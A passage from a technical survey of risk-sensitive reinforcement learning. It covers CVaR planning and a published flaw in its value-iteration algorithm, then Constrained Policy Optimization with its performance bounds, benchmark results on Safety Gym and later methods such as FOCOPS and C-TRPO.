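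The proof multiplies the factors along a path into a single weight. That weight lies between 0 and 1/α and averages to 1 over all paths, which is the set of weights that defines CVaR. (The paper's notation lets each factor depend only on the time and two successive states. In general, the equality needs an adversary who can react to the whole path.)

The limit on the product makes this less pessimistic than a standard robust MDP, where the worst can happen at every step. With α = 0.1, an adversary who makes one bad transition ten times as likely cannot make later bad transitions any more likely.

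To find a policy, Chow and colleagues add a running risk level y to the state. It starts at α, and after a transition that the adversary has multiplied by ξ, it becomes yξ. The planner then solves

V(x, y) = min_a [C(x, a) + γ max_ξ Σ P(x′ | x, a) ξ(x′) V(x′, yξ(x′))]

where C is the cost of a step, and ξ(x′) lies between 0 and 1/y. In Gagne and Dayan's example, y starts at 0.1. The adversary spends the whole budget on making the 10% chance of the fork a certainty, so y is 1 on arrival. The agent then compares plain averages, 0.7 against 0, and keeps to its plan.

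Since y can take any value between 0 and 1, the algorithm computes V at a limited number of values of y and interpolates between them. It repeats the update until V settles, a procedure called value iteration. Chow and colleagues stated that the result approaches the true optimum as the chosen values of y get closer together, and that one calculation gives the best policy for every α.

They tested it on a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles, using 21 risk levels. Each move carried a penalty of 1 and had a 5% chance of going in a random direction. A collision carried a penalty of 40 and ended the run. The calculation took about two hours. They then moved each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5 and, without recomputing the policies, ran each one 400 times on the altered maps.

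| | Ordinary policy | CVaR policy, α = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs out of 400 | more than 120 | 5 |
| Average cost of successful runs | 18.137 | 18.878 |

A route with a cost about 4% higher cut the failure rate from over 30% to just over 1%. The equivalence does not strictly explain this result, because the adversary can make a slip towards a known obstacle more likely but cannot put an obstacle in a cell that the map shows as empty. The CVaR policy probably did well because it stayed farther from all the obstacles, which also helps when they move.

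### The error in the value iteration

In 2023, Hau, Delage and colleagues, including Ghavamzadeh, showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm can miss the best policy no matter how many risk levels it uses. Ghavamzadeh had also co-authored the coherent-risk paper, and the group thanked Chow for comments that inspired the work.

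Their counterexample uses rewards and α = 0.5. A run starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In s₁, the agent can accept 0 or take a gamble with a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of −50. In s₂, it always gets 10. With the gamble, the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. Without it, the worst half of runs all return 0, so the CVaR is 0. This is the best possible value, but the value iteration gives 4.

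The algorithm gets the order of the choices wrong. A real agent fixes its policy first, and the adversary then picks the weights that hurt that policy most. The algorithm instead finds the best action separately for each risk level, as if the agent could see the adversary's weights before acting. This imaginary agent takes the 0 when the weight on s₁ is low and gambles when it is high. The adversary's best choice against it is a weight of 0.6 on s₁, which leaves an expected return of 4. The two actions tie at that weight, so the algorithm may choose the gamble.

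The faulty step therefore invalidates the claims that the algorithm returns an optimal policy and that its value approaches the true optimum as the grid gets finer. Similar equations still correctly evaluate a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level. The equivalence between CVaR and a limited adversary does not rely on the faulty step. The grid-world figures are still valid measurements, but they do not show that the tested policy was the best one for its α.

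Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, found that no algorithm using the same enlarged state can deliver the promised single policy for every α. In their example, the best action in one state at a running risk level of 0.5 depends on whether the agent started with α at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The enlarged state does not record the starting level, so one policy cannot be right for all three. They advise training a separate policy for each level.

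### Methods that avoid the error

An older approach, which Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011, adds the reward collected so far to the state instead of a risk level. It uses another formula for the CVaR of a return R:

CVaR = max_b {b − (1/α) E[max(0, b − R)]}

For the robot's shortcut at α = 0.1, the best b is 12, which gives 12 − 10 × (0.05 × 40) = −8. With b fixed, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall below b, and ordinary dynamic programming can do that if the state includes how much of b remains to be earned. The planner then searches for the best b. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample does not affect such methods. Researchers had moved away from these methods because the amount remaining can be any real number, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1.

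Some recent work again uses the running total. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) optimises static CVaR using a state that includes a real-valued budget. Lamarre and Kelly instead find exact CVaR-optimal routes for a planetary rover by searching forward through a tree of possible journeys, a method they tested on maps of Mars. Their search handles problems with a finite number of uncertain routes, so it does not replace value iteration in general.

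### Probabilities over models and "risk shaping"

A robust MDP treats every candidate model in its set alike, no matter how unlikely. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a 2015 survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor, Joelle Pineau and Tamar, covers Bayesian methods, which instead weight the models by their probability.

Suppose that, given the data, there is a 90% probability that the robot falls on 5% of its shortcut trips (expected return 10) and a 10% probability that it falls on 15% of them (expected return 6). A robust planner values the shortcut at 6, and a planner that averages over the models values it at 9.6. CVaR over the models can fall between them. At α = 0.2, it averages the returns over the worst 20% of the probability, which is split equally between the two models, and the value is 8.

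Every coherent risk measure corresponds to a set of altered probabilities. In the conclusion of the coherent-risk paper, Tamar and colleagues suggested that a designer could therefore choose the set to match the ways in which the model might be wrong. They called this "risk shaping" and thought it "may be the key for handling model misspecification". They gave no procedure for choosing the set, and noted that designing one would not be trivial.

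*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) combines the two approaches. It applies a coherent risk measure to the probabilities of the models, which are updated from data, and extends the 2015 gradient from a finite number of possibilities to a continuous range. The data determine how plausible each error is, and the designer chooses how heavily to weigh the bad ones. The adversary can only reweight models to which the designer initially gave some probability, so the method does not protect against an error that nobody considered.

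## 2017 to 2026: Constrained Policy Optimization and how it has held up

In Tamar's work from 2012 to 2015, danger counts only if it lowers the return. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Joshua Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel instead measure danger with a separate cost and train the agent to keep that cost below a limit. Achiam later made Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and thanked Held and Tamar there for their "invaluable" guidance on the project.

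### A separate limit on cost

A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions and a limit for each. With a single cost, let J_C(π) be the expected discounted total cost of policy π, and d its limit. The problem is then

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Linear programming solves this exactly when the model is small and known. CPO is for large problems where a neural network chooses the actions.

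A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They said that the designer cannot calculate before training which penalty will produce the required level of safety, and that even a penalty that makes the final policy safe does not keep the agent safe while it learns.

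They also reject risk measures applied to the return and limits on its variance, which together cover most of Tamar's earlier work, because these methods mix up safety with task performance. For example, heavy traffic and a fall down the stairs both lower the warehouse robot's return, so a risk-averse robot may give up some reward just to avoid delays.

But a standard CMDP limits only the expected total cost, which allows rare disasters. Suppose runs last 1,000 steps and the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per run. A policy meets this limit even if it is unsafe at every step of one run in 40, as long as it is perfectly safe in the other 39. Ray and colleagues note that a CMDP can limit the CVaR of the cost instead, but CPO limits the mean.

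A constraint covers only the harms that the designer included in the cost, so critics argue that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

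### Predicting the effect of a policy change

To keep every policy within the limit during training, the agent has to predict the cost of a new policy before trying it. The prediction uses the advantage A(s, a), which is the gain in expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy from the start. A known identity gives the exact difference between a new policy π′ and an old policy π:

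J(π′) − J(π) = E_new[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

E_new averages over the states the new policy visits and the actions it picks there. The agent has no data on those states, so it averages over the states the old policy visited instead. This average, E_old, still uses the new policy's actions. The agent can estimate it from old runs by importance sampling, using the ratio of new to old action probabilities.

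The error depends on how much the two policies differ. In each state, let D be half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Achiam and colleagues prove that the visited states then differ in total by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of D, because each changed action can affect all the later states. It follows that

|J(π′) − J(π) − E_old[A]/(1 − γ)| ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)² × average D

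where ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. The same bound holds for costs, with a cost advantage A_C in place of A. Earlier bounds used the largest difference between the policies in any state. An average is smaller, and the agent can estimate it from its runs.

### The CPO update

One possible update uses this bound directly. It subtracts the worst possible error from the predicted reward and adds it to the predicted cost, so that, in theory, the reward never falls and the cost never exceeds the limit. But when γ is close to 1, the error terms are so large that the policy hardly moves. CPO therefore drops them and uses a trust region, as in trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an earlier method without constraints. At each update, CPO tries to solve

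maximise E_old[A]

subject to J_C(π) + E_old[A_C]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL divergence ≤ δ

The KL divergence measures how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones. The objective and the cost constraint are surrogates, which estimate the true return and cost near the old policy.

Solving this exactly for a neural network is impractical, so CPO approximates it. Let x be the change in the parameters θ, g the gradient of the reward and b the gradient of the cost. Let c be the current cost minus the limit, which is negative when the policy is safe. For small changes, the reward and cost are roughly linear in x and the KL divergence is roughly quadratic:

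maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. This problem has as many unknowns as the network has parameters, often thousands. Its dual, an equivalent problem, has only two: a multiplier λ for the trust region and a multiplier ν for the cost. Achiam and colleagues give a formula for both when there is one constraint. The step is then

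x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb)

The multiplier ν works like a penalty on cost, but CPO recalculates it at each update. CPO avoids inverting H, which is very large, by estimating the products it needs with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure.

For a policy with two parameters, where H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.5, the trust region is a circle of radius 1. If g = (3, 4), b = (0, 1) and the cost is 0.6 below its limit, TRPO would take the step (0.6, 0.8), which raises the cost by 0.8 and breaks the limit. CPO computes λ = 3.75 and ν = 1.75 and takes the step (0.8, 0.6), which uses exactly the 0.6 margin and has a predicted gain in reward of 4.8 instead of 5. If the margin were 0.8 or more, ν would be zero and CPO would take the TRPO step.

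Three further features deal with the errors in these approximations:

- **Line search:** CPO shortens the proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy the surrogate constraints.
- **Recovery step:** If the policy is so far over the limit that no step within the trust region can bring it back, CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can. In the example, this step is (0, −1).
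- **Cost shaping:** CPO adds a safety margin to the cost. In most of the experiments, this was the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, as predicted by a second neural network. The agent therefore pays for approaching danger as well as for reaching it.

### What the guarantee is worth

Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as guaranteeing "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The KL limit keeps the average of D at or below √(δ/2), so the bound becomes

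J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400ε. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises it to about 5,600ε. If each unsafe step costs 1, no policy can have a discounted total above 1/(1 − γ), or 200, so the bound exceeds the worst possible total once ε is above about 0.036. Evidence that CPO keeps agents safe has to come from experiments, because the bound is so loose and because it assumes that CPO solves the surrogate problem exactly, which the practical algorithm does not do.

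### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but has to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The researchers trained a simple point and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a humanoid only on Circle. They used 5 random seeds for the point and 10 for the others.

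The main comparison was with a Lagrangian, or primal-dual, method. It also subtracts ν times the cost from the objective, but adjusts ν gradually:

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C − d))

At the paper's learning rate of α = 0.01, a cost 10 above the limit raises ν by only 0.1 per update. The ant in Circle roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates, and then its cost rose sharply before ν had grown enough to limit it. Starting ν at 1,000 kept the point agent safe but could greatly reduce its reward. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five settings and generally kept it there better than the Lagrangian method, without losing reward. TRPO broke the limits, which confirmed that the tasks were not safe by default.

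Experiments with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 showed how hard it is to choose a penalty in advance. In the Circle task, the ant incurred very high costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

Most of the published curves show the shaped cost, which includes the safety margin. Since shaping only adds to the cost, the true cost was lower. In a separate test of the true cost, CPO nearly met the limits without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining violations.

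CPO still needed some tuning. For the ant and the humanoid, a setting used to estimate the cost advantage had to be below 1, or CPO overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps.

### Worse results on harder tasks

In 2019, Achiam helped produce evidence against the method when he, Ray and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards. The robot is a point, a car or a four-legged machine called Doggo. The layout changes at the start of every run, so the agent can't memorise a safe path. Later benchmarks, such as *GUARD* (2023), build on Safety Gym.

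The limit was 25 unsafe steps per run of 1,000 steps. The table compares CPO with Lagrangian versions of TRPO and of PPO, a simpler algorithm related to TRPO. All figures are relative to PPO without constraints, which scores 1. "Violation" is how far the number of unsafe steps exceeded the limit at the end of training.

| | Reward, all 18 tasks | Violation, all 18 tasks | Reward, Doggo | Violation, Doggo |
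|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.552 | 1.065 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.0 | 0.021 |

CPO earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods but broke the limits far more. With Doggo, its violations were larger than those of PPO without any constraint. The Lagrangian methods kept Doggo safe, but it earned almost no reward, so none of the three constrained methods learned to do the task safely.

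Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their results contradict those of 2017. They attribute this to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new tasks are harder than the old ones. They did not test the full 2017 method, because they left out cost shaping. Shaping might have helped, since it spreads out a cost that otherwise appears only on contact with a hazard, but the Lagrangian methods met the limits without it. Ray and colleagues used three seeds per task and warn that their hand-tuned settings may not give each method's best performance.

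In the thesis, Achiam accepts the new result and describes work with Adam Stooke and Abbeel to improve the Lagrangian method. The ordinary update makes ν depend on the sum of past violations, so after a long violation ν can stay high even when the cost has fallen, which makes the cost swing around the limit. Their PID Lagrangian method, which borrows a standard technique from control engineering, also makes ν respond to the current violation and to how fast the cost is rising. This reduced the swings and made the results less sensitive to the learning rate.

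### FOCOPS

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trace CPO's errors to three sources: random sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, avoids the last two. It first works out the best update as if the policy could take any form. The answer multiplies each action's old probability by

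exp[(A − νA_C)/λ]

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Ordinary gradient steps then move the neural network towards this ideal policy. FOCOPS keeps λ fixed and adjusts ν gradually, as a Lagrangian method does.

Zhang and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move under a speed limit, with 10 seeds each. FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on all six, averaging 2,486 against 1,040 on the two-legged Walker. But CPO's average cost was below the limit on every robot, while FOCOPS went slightly over on two and TRPO-Lagrangian on four. CPO's low reward and low cost here are the opposite of its results on Safety Gym.

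The type of cost may explain the difference. A cost based on speed gives the agent information at every step, whereas a robot in Safety Gym may go a long time without touching a hazard. Rare costs make the cost gradient noisier, and CPO uses that gradient to limit how far each update moves the policy.

### C-TRPO

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) points to another weakness of CPO. The cost doesn't affect CPO's updates until a step would reach the limit, and the policy then moves right up to it. With noisy estimates, the policy often exceeds the limit and has to recover, so its cost swings around the limit.

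Their method, C-TRPO, changes the shape of the trust region by adding a term to the KL divergence. The term grows as the cost approaches the limit, so moves towards the limit count as larger. In the earlier example, with the paper's recommended settings, the step becomes about (0.77, 0.39). It uses 0.39 of the 0.6 margin, whereas CPO uses all of it. The predicted gain in reward falls from 4.8 to about 3.9. As the weight on the extra term goes to zero, the update approaches CPO's.

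With exact calculations, a policy that starts safe would stay safe. In practice the agent has to estimate its costs, so C-TRPO also needs a recovery step. Once the policy exceeds the cost limit, C-TRPO reduces the cost until it reaches 80% of the limit, which stops the policy from immediately exceeding it again.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on Safety Gymnasium, a newer benchmark. They used four navigation tasks and four tasks with speed limits, and ran 5 seeds on each. C-TRPO's reward was competitive with the best, and on average its final policies satisfied the constraints, while CPO's did not. Its total violations over training were also smaller than those of the other high-reward methods. P3O had even smaller violations but earned less reward. C-TRPO without the longer recovery still had smaller violations than CPO with it, so the longer recovery does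 not account for the whole improvement.

CPO compared better with other methods in the same tests than it had in Safety Gym. Its total violation during training was smaller than PPO-Lagrangian's on all eight tasks and smaller than FOCOPS's on seven. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues had found that CPO had higher costs than PPO-Lagrangian, both at the end of training and in total during training. The studies used different tasks and settings, and CPO's ranking evidently depends on them.

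The CMDP formulation has lasted better than the CPO algorithm. FOCOPS and the PID method keep the formulation's separate cost and limit but replace CPO's way of solving the problem. C-TRPO stays closer to CPO.

### From simulation to real use

All these experiments took place in simulation, where an unsafe step harms nobody. A Safety Gym agent that averaged 25 unsafe steps per run would take 250,000 of them over 10 million steps of training. Ray and colleagues see this as a basic limit of methods that, like CPO, learn only from fresh experience, because the agent has to keep taking unsafe steps to learn about them. They suggest methods that reuse old data or learn a model of the environment.

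In his thesis, Achiam also warns against treating success on Safety Gym as evidence that a real system is safe, because the simulated hazards are crude versions of those that robots face. He argues that AI safety researchers mostly ignore the practices of engineers in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, who identify hazards and set safety requirements throughout a system's life. A question-answering system, for example, will not give reliable medical advice, however good its constrained learning algorithm, unless someone first assembles correct medical data and ways to test its answers.
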